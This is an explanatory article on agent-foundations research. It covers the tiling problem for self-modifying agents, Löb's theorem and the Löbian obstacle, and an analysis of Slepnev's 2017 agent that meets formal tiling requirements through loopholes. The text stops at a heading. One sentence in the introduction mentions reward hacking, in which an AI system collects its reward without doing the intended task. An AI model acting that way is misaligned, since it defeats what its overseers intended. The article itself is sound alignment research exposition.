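# Cheating in formal alignment problems: solutions that meet the stated requirements without solving the problem

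## The tiling problem and the requirements set for a solution

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that studies idealised reasoning agents using logic, probability and decision theory. Researchers in this field often start with an informal problem, one they can state only in ordinary words. They turn it into a list of formal requirements, then look for a mathematical object that provably meets them. A degenerate solution is a proposal that meets every requirement through a loophole in how they were written, without solving the informal problem. One example is an agent from 2017, designed for what researchers call the tiling problem, whose author said that it cheats. Degenerate solutions differ from reward hacking, in which an AI system collects its reward without doing the intended task, because both the flawed requirements and the proposal that meets them come from researchers.

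### Agents that build their successors

The tiling problem concerns agents that build other agents. These include an AI system that rewrites its own source code, which in effect builds a successor that shares most of the old code and takes over the old hardware. If each successor builds another of much the same design, the pattern repeats like the tiles on a floor, and researchers say that the agent tiles. Informally, the problem is how an agent can have good reason to trust a successor built like itself, given that this successor will build successors of its own.

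Abram Demski (2024), in *seeking collaborators*, gives a more general version. He asks when a predecessor agent will choose to modify a successor agent, where the two are usually the same agent at different times. He says a set of properties tiles if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change those properties. The properties of interest include those that make an agent safe. A designer who has given the first agent a harmless goal wants some assurance that the goal will survive many rewrites.

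Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still lists as a draft. They place their agents in a deterministic world and give them a complete description of it, so an agent can hope to prove what each action will lead to. If trust between generations breaks down even in a world this easy, ignorance about the world cannot be the cause. Requiring proof where it is available also has a practical benefit, because an agent that rewrites itself a hundred times, with an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake each time, has only about a 37% chance of surviving intact.

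The parent cannot avoid the need for trust by working out the successor's moves in advance. If it could do that, it would already have the ability it hoped to gain by building the successor. Chess computers are the usual example. The builders of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its moves against him, since anyone who could do so would have played at its level. According to *Vingean reflection*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanations about AI alignment, they had a well-grounded abstract belief that the program was trying to win and reasoned effectively to that end, based on how it searched the tree of possible games.

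Vingean reflection is reasoning about a cognitive system, especially one very similar to oneself, when one cannot predict its exact outputs. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who remarked on the difficulty of writing characters more intelligent than their author. The term covers an agent reasoning about itself as well as a parent agent reasoning about its successor. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player with a model of itself. The player would not spend another minute on a move if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, but it cannot know in advance what those thoughts will be. The same article calls an agent reflectively stable when the way it thinks is also the way it wants to think. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later took up a harder case, in which an agent must reason reliably about future versions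 of itself even when they are far more intelligent than it is. Their abstract appears in MIRI's *New report: "Vingean Reflection"* (2015).

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's setting, an agent has a formal theory, made up of axioms and rules of inference, and believes the theorems it can prove in that theory. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, so a computer can check it mechanically. Formulas and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so some of PA's statements about numbers amount to statements about what PA proves. The symbol □φ stands for the arithmetical statement that a proof of φ exists in the theory.

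A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. The Open Logic Project's *The Second Incompleteness Theorem* expresses the consistency of PA as the sentence Con(PA), meaning that PA does not prove 0 = 1. Ruling out 0 = 1 is enough, because every sentence follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1.

Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. No single sentence of PA expresses the soundness of PA, so logicians use an infinite family of sentences, □φ → φ, one for every φ. Con(PA) is the member of that family in which φ is "0 = 1", because in PA, denying a statement is equivalent to asserting that it implies 0 = 1.

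A theory can be consistent without being sound. For example, if PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when we add the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. An agent reasoning in this enlarged theory would never derive a contradiction, but it would prove that a computer searching for a contradiction in PA must eventually stop. It might then make important decisions that depend on the search ending.

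Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems limit what formal systems can prove. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states them, the first holds that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements of its own language. The second holds that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, so PA, if it is consistent, does not prove Con(PA).

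The proof of the first incompleteness theorem uses a sentence that asserts its own unprovability in PA. PA cannot prove the sentence, but someone reasoning from outside PA can see that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses this example to distinguish truth from provability. Similarly, a designer may have good reason to believe that an agent's theory is sound, while the agent, confined to that theory, cannot prove it.

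### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem extends Gödel's second theorem from consistency to every sentence. Its origin is a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about the opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence that asserts its own provability: can the theory prove it? Martin Löb's answer was yes, and his argument gave a general result, which *Provability Logic*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, dates to 1953 and which appeared in print in 1955. For a theory T such as PA:

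If T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ.

A sensible theory proves □φ → φ only for those φ that it also proves. One might have expected it to prove this for every φ, since □φ → φ just means that if the theory proves φ, then φ is true.

The argument needs three facts about provability. First, if T proves φ, then T also proves □φ. Second, T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ. Third, T proves □φ → □□φ. Gödel's diagonalisation technique then gives, for any φ, a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. Informally, L means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

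1. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. Provability passes through both implications, so T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T also proves □L → □□L, by the last of the three facts.
4. Together these give □L → □φ.
5. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 4, this gives □L → φ.
6. But □L → φ is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore T proves □L.
7. From □L and step 5, T proves φ.

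Steps 1 to 4 hold for any sentence φ. Step 5 supposes that T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", and this supposition is what allows T to prove φ itself. If φ is "0 = 1", the result is that T proves 0 = 1 if it proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. Henkin's sentence is another special case. T proves that the sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so T proves the implication that the theorem requires, and therefore proves the sentence.

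The theorem does not undermine any proof that has already been found. Since PA proves that 2 + 6 = 8, the statement "if PA proves that 2 + 6 = 8, then 2 + 6 = 8" follows immediately. But PA lacks a general guarantee for proofs that nobody has found yet, and a parent that builds a successor needs that guarantee.

### The Löbian obstacle

In one example, an agent must fill two registers, each holding one number, so that the numbers sum to 8 and multiply to 12. The answer is 2 and 6. The agent receives $20 for a correct pair, loses $1000 for a wrong pair, and gets $0 if nothing happens. Guessing has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 98% sure of its numbers (the break-even point is 1000/1020), so it is reasonable for the agent to act only on proof.

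Suppose the agent builds a second agent to write the numbers instead of writing them itself. Call the parent A₁ and its theory T₁, and the successor A₀ and its theory T₀. The subscripts count downward because the theories will turn out to shrink. Let G be the statement that the goal is achieved, and let □₀ stand for provability in T₀.

1. The successor takes an action b only after it has found a proof in T₀ that b leads to G. The parent can establish this by examining the design, for instance by checking that the circuit which writes to the registers stays switched off until a proof checker has accepted a proof. So T₁ proves that, for every action b of the successor, b → □₀(b → G).
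2. Building the successor is itself an action, and the parent also acts only on proof. Before it builds A₀ it needs a proof in T₁ that whatever A₀ does will lead to G: for every b, b → G. (If A₀ finds no proof and does nothing, the result is the harmless 0 dollars.)
3. The parent therefore has to get from "there is a proof in T₀ that b leads to G" to "b leads to G". This step is □₀(b → G) → (b → G), for every b. It asserts the soundness of T₀ for statements about actions and the goal.
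4. If the successor reasons in the same theory as the parent, T₀ is T₁, and Löb's theorem applies. T₁ proves the step only for those actions that it already proves to be successful, and so it has no general assurance about the rest.

In the register example, let b be the action of writing 3 and 5, which sum to 8 but multiply to 15. Before the parent can approve the successor, it must prove that the successor won't write this pair. The successor will write it only if it finds a proof in T₀ that 3 × 5 = 12. Such a proof exists only if T₀ is inconsistent, in which case T₀ proves everything. The parent can therefore approve the successor only by proving that T₀ is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot do this when T₀ is its own theory. Although the parent can prove that 3 × 5 = 15, it cannot prove that its own theory doesn't also prove that 3 × 5 = 12.

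LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in terms of trust. For agents that share their axioms in a deterministic logical system, trust comes from a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true, and Löb's theorem obstructs that proof. "Trust" here is a technical word for a relation between two theories and doesn't imply anything about how an agent regards its successors.

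A parent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. For the registers, it is enough for the parent to use PA with the added axiom Con(PA) and the successor to use PA alone. The parent can then prove that PA has no proof of 3 × 5 = 12, and the same argument works for every other wrong pair. Consistency is not enough for tasks with more complicated goals, since a consistent theory may prove falsehoods about them, so the parent needs axioms asserting that the successor's theory is sound. In both cases, the approval depends on axioms that the successor lacks.

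A successor that builds its own successor is in the same position, but with a weaker theory. Suppose the first agent starts from PA with ten layers of axioms on top, each asserting the soundness of everything beneath it. Its successor can have nine layers, the next can have eight, and the eleventh agent has plain PA. That agent can build a successor only by giving it a fragment of arithmetic.

Adding more layers, even infinitely many, delays the end of the chain of successors but does not prevent it. Logicians number such layers with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. An agent at the first infinite level must still give its successor a specific lower level, and every lower level is finite. Higher ordinals allow longer chains, but no descending chain of ordinals goes on forever.

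Each step down to a weaker theory also reduces what the agent can prove. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new heads by a fixed rule after every cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. PA proves this for trees of any one given height, but it does not prove the general statement covering all heights. PA with added axioms for PA's soundness does prove the general statement, because each height has a proof in PA and what PA proves is true. An agent that passes from the stronger theory to PA loses the general theorem and any plan that depended on it. The successor was meant to be a more capable agent, but the logic the parent uses to approve a successor forces the parent to build one that can prove less.

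### The Vingean, tiling and naturalistic principles

The derivation relied on several assumptions about the parent and the successor, and an agent that violates one of them can easily avoid the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore set out three principles for self-modifying agents, each of which rules out an easy way to avoid it. Later proposals have to be judged against these principles.

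The Vingean principle is that the parent must trust its successor without knowing the successor's exact thoughts and actions in advance. In the formal version, the parent's reasoning may refer to those actions only inside quantifiers, the logical expressions for "for every" and "there is". The statement "for every action b of the successor, b → □₀(b → G)" is allowed because b is a variable and names no particular action, while "the successor will write 2 and 6" is not. The parent may examine how the successor chooses, down to the wiring between the proof checker and the registers, but it may not compute what the successor will choose.

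Without this principle, no obstacle remains. The parent simulates the successor, sees that it will write 2 and 6, and checks that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. It then has a proof that doesn't rely on the soundness of any other agent's theory, but it has also done all of the successor's work. The waste is small for a puzzle this simple, but a successor is worth building only for problems that the parent could not have worked through beforehand. The formal rule captures that idea indirectly, because it restricts the form of the parent's statements, which is imperfect evidence of how much the parent has worked out.

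The tiling principle is that an agent must be able to approve successors similar to itself in both design and reasoning. Most changes that a self-improving agent would want to make are modest, such as a faster search routine or a bug fix, and it would be odd if each one forced the agent to adopt a weaker mathematical theory. A parent that uses PA with Con(PA) and builds a successor that uses PA satisfies the Vingean principle, since it reasons about all of the successor's actions at once. It fails the tiling principle, because the successor cannot do for the next generation what the parent did for it. Satisfying the tiling principle requires an endless line of agents that can all rely on proofs in some fixed theory such as PA, which is impossible in a chain where each agent uses a weaker theory than its parent.

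The naturalistic principle is that an agent must judge building an agent by the same criterion as any other action. This principle reflects the view that a real agent is part of the world it acts on and has to reason about itself as one more physical thing in it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this view with traditional models of rational action, in which the agent is cleanly separate from its environment and acts on it from outside. Patrick LaVictoire connects the view to logic in a note presented in MIRI's *New report: "An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research"* (2015). He explains that Löb's theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

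An agent without the naturalistic principle could have one rule for ordinary actions and another for building agents. It would demand a proof of success before taking an ordinary action, but it would approve any successor that shared its goal and theory, with no proof that the theory is sound. So Löb's theorem would not stop the parent from approving a copy of itself, or the copy from approving another.

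This has some merit, because the designers have good grounds for believing that PA is sound and could build that confidence into the agent. But the extra rule has no connection to the goal. In the register example, writing 2 and 6 and starting a program that writes 2 and 6 both earn the same 20 dollars, and nothing in the task explains why the agent should hold them to different standards. It is also unclear how many such rules the agent would need. A successor with the same goal and an improved search routine is no longer an exact copy, so the designers would have to decide in advance which differences are acceptable. The agent would need a similar rule for its own memory. If it remembers proving a theorem yesterday but has not kept the proof, it can use the theorem today only by inferring truth from provability, which is the same step that Löb's theorem blocks between parent and successor.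 The earlier technical solutions to the tiling problem nevertheless use a split decision criterion of this kind, which is one reason the researchers who proposed them regarded them as partial.

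## An agent that meets the requirements by fixing its policy in advance

In *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* (2017), Vladimir Slepnev set a toy problem, meant as a fair formal version of the tiling problem, and described an agent that earns the maximum score on it. The agent chooses a policy, a complete rule for handling any input, before it looks at the input it has received. It needs neither a special rule for building successors nor a weaker theory in each generation. Slepnev, who posts online as cousin_it, wrote the post after a conversation with Wei Dai, who originated the decision theory that the agent resembles.

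### The toy problem

A program U, the universe, runs a game with a fixed number of rounds. In round i, it gives the current agent the source code of a program Pᵢ and a number Nᵢ, the maximum number of computation steps the agent may use. The agent must return its prediction of Pᵢ's output and the source code of the agent that will play the next round. The final utility is the total number of points, at most one per round.

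Nᵢ steps are too few to run Pᵢ, but more than enough to find a proof in PA that Pᵢ outputs some particular value. This is possible because a short proof can settle the result of a very long computation. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 10³⁰ one at a time and reports whether the total is even needs at least 10³⁰ steps, but proving that the total is even takes only a few lines with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

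The questions get harder from round to round, so the first agent cannot answer them all before play begins. Slepnev also assumes that every Nᵢ is so large that a fixed amount of preliminary work is negligible by comparison.

U scores each answer in three steps:

1. U runs Pᵢ to the end, however long that takes, and compares the output with the agent's answer.
2. U checks that a search can find a PA proof about the output of Pᵢ in far fewer than Nᵢ steps. It ignores which output the proof gives.
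3. U awards the point if the answer was right or if the check in step 2 failed.

Under the third step, an agent can earn a point for a wrong answer when no short proof exists. This rule is meant to let the agent prove things about questions it has not yet seen. The agent has no time to confirm that every future question has a short proof, but it can argue by cases. If a short proof exists, a successor that searches for proofs in PA will find an answer, and if none exists, the successor gets the point anyway. All the questions in the game do have short proofs, so U never actually awards a point for a wrong answer.

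If U scored the agent's answer against the one in the proof, an agent could score by repeating whatever PA proves, whether or not it is true. U instead compares the agent's answer with the real output, so an agent that relies on PA needs some reason to think that PA's proofs about programs are right.

Slepnev adds two conditions. The first, his version of the naturalistic principle, is that the agent must use the same logic to answer the question and to design its successor. The second is that the agent must be able to reproduce itself in every round. A first agent that builds a different, custom-made program to play the remaining rounds fails the second condition, even if that program goes on copying itself.

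### Quining

A program can obtain its own source code by quining. The usual method is to store a quoted copy of the program's working part and rebuild the full text from it. This way the program doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The following instruction works similarly: *Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it ends up with the instruction itself. Once a program has its full text, it can print it, run it or prove theorems about it. Slepnev's agent uses quining to obtain the source code of U, which includes the agent's own code.

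Quining also offers a simple way to trust a successor. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post from a few days earlier, Slepnev considered a program X that answers one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor they accept says yes, and so on. A program that says yes to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself is a winner. It only compares its successor's text with its own, and Slepnev considers it too sensitive to implementation details, since it would reject a copy with one harmless edit.

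He also considers a program X that accepts Y only if PA proves that Y is a winner. X wins too, but it rejects copies of itself because PA can't prove that X is a winner. If PA could, it would also prove that X rejects any program Y that says no to chocolate. But X rejects Y only if PA has no proof that Y is a winner. Since PA proves that Y is a loser, proving that it has no proof that Y is a winner would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

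The later toy problem requires the agent to reproduce itself, which rules out a similarly trivial solution. Without this requirement, the first agent could build a program that solves each question using PA and names an exact copy of itself as its successor. From the second round on, no agent would judge whether a successor was worth building.

### Programs A and B

Slepnev's solution consists of two programs, A and B. U runs A as the agent in every round. A passes its input to B and returns whatever B returns. In the pseudocode below, K is a fixed number of steps, small compared with every Nᵢ.

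```
program A(P, N):
    for at most K steps, search PA + Con(PA) for proofs of the form
        "if every instance of A delegates to X, then U returns u"
    pick the program X with the highest u found
    return X(P, N)

program B(P, N):
    for slightly fewer than N steps, search for proofs in PA
    at the first proof of "P outputs v":
        return (v, source code of A)
    if the steps run out:
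        return (0, source code of A)
```

A does not use P or N until its last line. B stops slightly before N steps because A has already used some of them to choose B. B contains A's source code as text, while A has to find B among all possible programs. The last two lines of B are added to Slepnev's description because B must return something even if its search fails.

Here is a three-round game with invented figures. K is a million steps, which is unrealistically small for a search through proofs.

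| Round | Allowance Nᵢ | Steps to run Pᵢ | Steps to find a PA proof | Steps A uses to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁷ | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ | 10¹³ | 10⁶ |

In round 1, A receives P₁ and sets it aside. It spends a million steps, a thousandth of its allowance, on the search that leads it to B. B then searches PA and, after ten million steps, finds a proof that P₁ outputs 7. It returns 7 together with the source code of A. U runs P₁ for 10¹⁵ steps, confirms that it outputs 7, and awards the point.

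In round 2, U starts a new instance of A, which has no memory of the first. This instance repeats the search and gets the same result, because neither U nor A has changed and the search does not depend on the question. B finds a proof that P₂ outputs 0 and again names A. In round 3 the same thing happens with an output of 12, and U returns 3, the highest possible utility.

The first instance could not have answered the second question itself, because it had only one billion steps and finding that proof takes ten billion. Slepnev argues that the agent satisfies the Vingean principle, since it has no time to solve all the questions in advance and chooses beforehand only which program will solve them.

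### Why A picks B

A picks B if its search finds a proof that B earns the full score and no proof that some other program earns more. The first condition requires PA + Con(PA) to prove that if every instance of A delegates to B, then U returns the number of rounds.

1. Suppose that every instance of A delegates to B. U runs A in round 1, so B produces the output, and B names A as successor whatever the question is.
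2. U therefore runs A again in round 2, where the same thing happens. By induction, B answers the question in every round. PA can prove this by examining the programs.
3. Take any round i. If no search can find a PA proof about Pᵢ in far fewer than Nᵢ steps, U awards the point regardless of the answer.
4. If a search can find one, B has enough time to find a proof that Pᵢ outputs some value v. Let w be the value that Pᵢ really outputs.
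5. PA proves that Pᵢ outputs w, because a finished computation can be written out, step by step, as a proof. If v were different from w, PA would prove that the same program outputs two different values, which is a contradiction. By Con(PA), v equals w, and B's answer is right.
6. B gets the point in every round, so U returns the number of rounds.

The argument never mentions the content of a particular question. It refers to Pᵢ and Nᵢ only as variables, so harder questions do not make the proof longer, and a fixed K can be large enough to reach it. No program can score more than one point per round, so B is at least tied for first place. (A false proof that another program scores more would be a problem, but whether one can exist depends on the exact meaning of "if every instance of A delegates to X".)

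### Why Con(PA) is enough

As in the register example, A needs to assume only that PA is consistent, not that it is sound, because a finite computation can confirm the answer to every question. Once Pᵢ has halted with output w, PA has a proof of the correct answer, even if that proof is far too long to write down. Any proof of a wrong answer would contradict it, so PA cannot prove a wrong answer to these questions if it is consistent.

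This depends on Pᵢ halting, which Slepnev's post leaves implicit. If Pᵢ ran forever, U could not finish scoring a round, and A cannot prove that U returns a particular utility unless it can prove that U finishes. A designer can easily ensure that Pᵢ halts by making each program stop and output 0 if it is still running after, say, 10³⁰ steps.

Con(PA) would not be enough for programs that might run forever. If PA proved that a program outputs 7 when it actually runs forever, no finished computation would contradict the proof, so PA could be wrong about the program and still be consistent. For example, the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it wrongly proves that a search for a contradiction in PA halts. To rule out such errors, A would need an axiom saying that if PA proves that a program halts, the program does halt. PA + Con(PA) does not prove this.

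Slepnev calls PA + Con(PA) the weakest possible theory for the task, because the agent must create successors that trust PA. But B only considers proofs it can find in fewer than Nᵢ steps, so PA could prove that none of them is wrong through a check of each one, without assuming Con(PA). That check would take at least as much work as B's search, and A can run for only K steps, whereas the axiom Con(PA) covers every round at once.

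### Why Löb's theorem does not stop A

The parent and its successor are both copies of A, so they use the same theory, PA + Con(PA). By Löb's theorem, the parent therefore could not infer that an action is good just because the successor has proved it good in that theory.

A can avoid this inference because it never relies on its successor's proofs in PA + Con(PA). The successor uses that theory only to choose a program to delegate to. When the parent evaluates B, it assumes that every instance chooses B and works out what follows, so it doesn't need the successor to have a good argument for that choice. After the choice, the successor reasons in PA alone, and the parent can trust those results because it has Con(PA) as an axiom.

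Suppose instead that an agent read P₂ before searching PA + Con(PA) for the best program for that question. Its first instance would not have time to work out how the choice depends on P₂, so it would need to prove that any choice its successor might justify in PA + Con(PA) is good. Even ruling out choices based on contradictory proofs would require the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which that theory cannot prove.

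A commenter on Slepnev's post generalized this method. An agent does a small amount of very predictable reasoning in a strong theory and the rest in PA. When it thinks about similar agents, it simulates their use of the strong theory and trusts whatever they do in PA. The commenter proposed replacing Con(PA) with axioms for the soundness of PA to make the method work for a wider range of problems.

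The commenter also applied the method to memory. An agent that remembers a theorem but not its proof could rerun the short part of its earlier reasoning that used the strong theory, then trust the long part, which used only PA, without repeating it. However, every instance might have to simulate every other instance's use of the strong theory, and the number of simulations could grow out of control. The commenter was cautiously optimistic, because an agent can simulate the use of the soundness axioms without relying on them.

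### How ties decide whether A reproduces itself

Programs other than B can also earn the full score. Let C be a program that answers questions exactly as B does but names C, rather than A, as its successor. If A delegates to C in round 1, then C plays every later round. A proof much like the one for B shows that C gets the same number of points. But A disappears after the first round, replaced by a custom-made program that reproduces itself by quining.

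So utility alone does not lead A to reproduce itself. Slepnev acknowledges this, but says A will do so "given the right tie-breaking". He does not specify a rule, but a suitable one is easy to write. Among the programs with the highest proved utility, A picks one that names A as its successor, and if several do, it picks the one with the shortest source code. This rule does not affect the score, and it makes the agent pass itself on in every round, as required.

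### Choosing a policy before seeing the input

A chooses its policy before it considers its input, an approach that comes from updateless decision theory (UDT). An ordinary agent takes in new information and then picks the best action given that information. An updateless agent picks the response that would have been best to plan before it had the information. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin and will pay an agent $100 on heads, but only if the agent would hand over $10 on tails. If the coin lands on tails, an ordinary agent refuses to pay because it has nothing to gain. An updateless agent pays because, before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of $45.

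An ordinary agent that heard about the bargain before the toss would want to bind itself to pay, perhaps by rewriting its own code. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* explains that a UDT agent has no need to bind or modify itself, because it honours all the commitments it would have wanted to make. The article therefore describes UDT as a theory that tiles.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* distinguishes several versions of UDT. UDT 1.0 considers each action separately and calculates the expected utility if its code outputs that action in response to the current observation. UDT 1.1 finds the best overall policy, then takes the action that policy prescribes for the observation. Different instances of an agent can therefore coordinate, because they all follow the same policy. UDT 2 represents policies as programs and also chooses how long to think before settling on one.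 In a related approach, policy selection, the agent has a small fixed amount of time to choose a policy before it thinks further.

A is close to policy selection, with programs as its policies and K steps as its fixed time. In policy selection, an agent that has thought only briefly may choose badly, and *Conceptual Problems* notes that the best available theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty guarantees almost nothing about beliefs that early. The toy problem avoids this difficulty because B postpones the hard part, finding the answers, until the questions arrive. Early on, A only has to establish that B will succeed, which the scoring rule makes easy to prove.

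Slepnev suggests that A can also handle the usual test cases for UDT and any tiling problem where quining would work. He says an optimist could call A a version of UDT that solves the tiling problem, but he finds that conclusion unsatisfactory.

### Two readings of "if every instance of A delegates to B"

A compares programs by asking, for each one, what U would return if every instance of A delegated to it. But A is deterministic and will delegate to only one program. For any other program, the supposed case is logically impossible because it contradicts what A's code does. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls statements about such cases counterpossibles and argues that an agent embedded in its environment needs a theory of them. The paper discusses one attempt based on graphical models and another based on proof search. Slepnev's post does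 not specify how A should interpret its supposition, and there are two natural interpretations.

The first is substitution, in which A evaluates B by considering a modified universe where B runs wherever A would have run, and proving what that universe returns. The modified universe is a different program with a definite output, so this involves nothing impossible. The substitution must also cover later rounds, so when B names A as successor, the modified universe must run B in place of the new instance of A.

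A drawback is that the modified universe must identify the instances of A, most obviously by searching for A's source code. This search can fail in Newcomb's problem, a standard test for decision theories. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. If the predictor simulates the agent with a program that behaves identically but has different source code, the search will miss it. The agent will then treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes.

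The second reading treats the supposition as a material conditional, an ordinary "if ... then" statement in arithmetic. Slepnev used such conditionals in an earlier model of decision-making, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which describes a deterministic agent inside a deterministic world that calls it. *Controlling Constant Programs* explains that neither that model nor UDT needs the outcome to depend on the agent through an explicit parameter. The agent can prove a connection between its own output and the world's, even if the world's code does not contain the agent's code word for word. This reading suits Newcomb's problem better, and it fits Slepnev's suggestion that A can handle the usual tests for UDT.

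However, a material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If A does not delegate to some program D, then "if A delegates to D, U returns 0" is true, and so is "if A delegates to D, U returns a million". A theory that can prove that A will not delegate to D can therefore prove such a statement for any utility value.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a small example of how this can mislead an agent. The agent chooses between action 1, which pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2, which always pays 5. It takes action 1 only if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10". Since PA is consistent, action 1 looks like the better choice. But PA proves that action 1 leads to 0:

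1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA has a proof that action 1 leads to 10.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. Combining the two, PA proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA must then be inconsistent, so the payoff is 0.

Each step can be carried out inside PA. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The conditional "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" is true because the agent never takes action 1.

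This difficulty had already come up in work on tiling agents. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, examined the criterion from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, under which an agent takes an action only after proving that the action implies its goal. That implication is also a material conditional. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent choosing between five dollars and ten may take the five because it has found a proof that taking the ten leads to nothing. Slepnev himself, writing as cousin_it (2012), had constructed an example of such a proof in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, where a malicious proof searcher gives an agent a valid proof that leads it to a bad choice.

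In the tiling toy problem, the second reading is less damaging, provided that PA + Con(PA) is sound. Suppose A finds a proof that if it delegates to D, U returns a million points, and this is the highest utility it has found. A then delegates to D, so by soundness U must return a million. But U cannot return more than the number of rounds, so no such proof exists.

An unduly low value could still do harm if A kept only the first value it found for each program. A might find that delegating to B yields 0, choose a program that yields 1, and thereby make the statement about B true. Slepnev's A avoids this by picking the highest utility found in its whole search. That search includes the proof that B earns the full score, and finding a lower value for B does not displace it. Whichever program A picks must then earn the full score.

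The two readings therefore give the same score in this game, but they rest on different assumptions. Under substitution, A evaluates each program in a universe where its supposition holds, and the designer must say what counts as an instance of A. Under the material conditional, the designer doesn't have to identify the instances, but must rely on PA + Con(PA) being sound and on A's search finding the straightforward proof about B.

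## Whether that agent cheats, and which requirement it exploits

Slepnev presented A as arguably meeting every requirement, but only by cheating, and he expected tiling researchers to reject it. His game has one condition for each of the three principles in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. A satisfies all three conditions as written, but serves their purposes less well.

| Principle | Condition in the game | How A meets it | What the principle was for |
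|---|---|---|---|
| Vingean | The first agent has too little time to answer every question in advance | A chooses B without working on any question | The parent can trust a successor whose thoughts it could not work out beforehand |
| Tiling | The agent can reproduce itself in every round | B names A as the next agent | The parent can approve successors similar to itself, including improved ones, without giving them a weaker theory |
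| Naturalistic | The agent uses the same logic to answer the question and to design its successor | A single search for the highest proved utility settles both tasks | The agent judges building another agent by its effect on the goal, like any other action |

### The Vingean condition

In each round, an agent gives an answer and chooses which program plays next. The limit on computation steps prevents the first agent from working out later answers, but nothing in the game prevents it from working out which programs its successors will choose.

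A's proof that B earns the full score refers to the answers only through variables, as the formal version of the Vingean principle requires. But the proof also relies on the fact that the successor will appoint one particular program, A.

The principle allows a parent to know its successor's design but not its successor's decisions. Appointing the next agent is a decision, so on a strict reading A violates the principle there. In *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, Slepnev argues that A has no time to solve the questions in advance. That is a good defence with respect to the answers, but the tiling problem is about trusting a successor that will build its own successors, and A has already decided which agent its successor will appoint.

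### The tiling condition

The game requires the agent to reproduce itself, and an exact copy is enough. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted agents to be able to approve modest changes, such as a faster search routine. A later comment on Slepnev's post points out that A can approve some of these, for example removing an inefficiency that provably has no effect on the choice of B.

To see why, let A′ be A without the inefficiency, and let B′ be a version of B that names A′ as the next agent. Suppose A can prove that A′ always chooses the same program as A. If A delegates to B′, then A′ does too, so B′ plays every round and earns the full score.

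The same comment adds that this doesn't matter much. A might as well delete all its code for choosing B and choose a program like C, which names itself and earns the same score. A meets the tiling condition by passing on code that has no further use.

### The naturalistic condition

A comes closest to the purpose of the naturalistic principle. It evaluates B by the utility that U returns, which depends on both the answers and the successors. It also doesn't approve copies of itself without proof.

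The tie-breaking rule departs slightly from the naturalistic principle, because its preference for programs that name A has no connection to the score. The rule is much milder than a separate criterion for successors, since it never leads A to accept a lower utility, but A needs it to meet the tiling condition.

It is also debatable whether A uses the same logic for both tasks. A reasons in PA + Con(PA) to choose B, which then handles both tasks. B reasons in PA about the question, but it produces the successor by copying stored text, which involves no reasoning.

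The main loophole is therefore in the Vingean condition, which applies to the questions but not to the choice of successor. The tiling condition makes the loophole easy to exploit, because an agent that always appoints an exact copy of itself is easy to predict.

### Arguments for and against the charge

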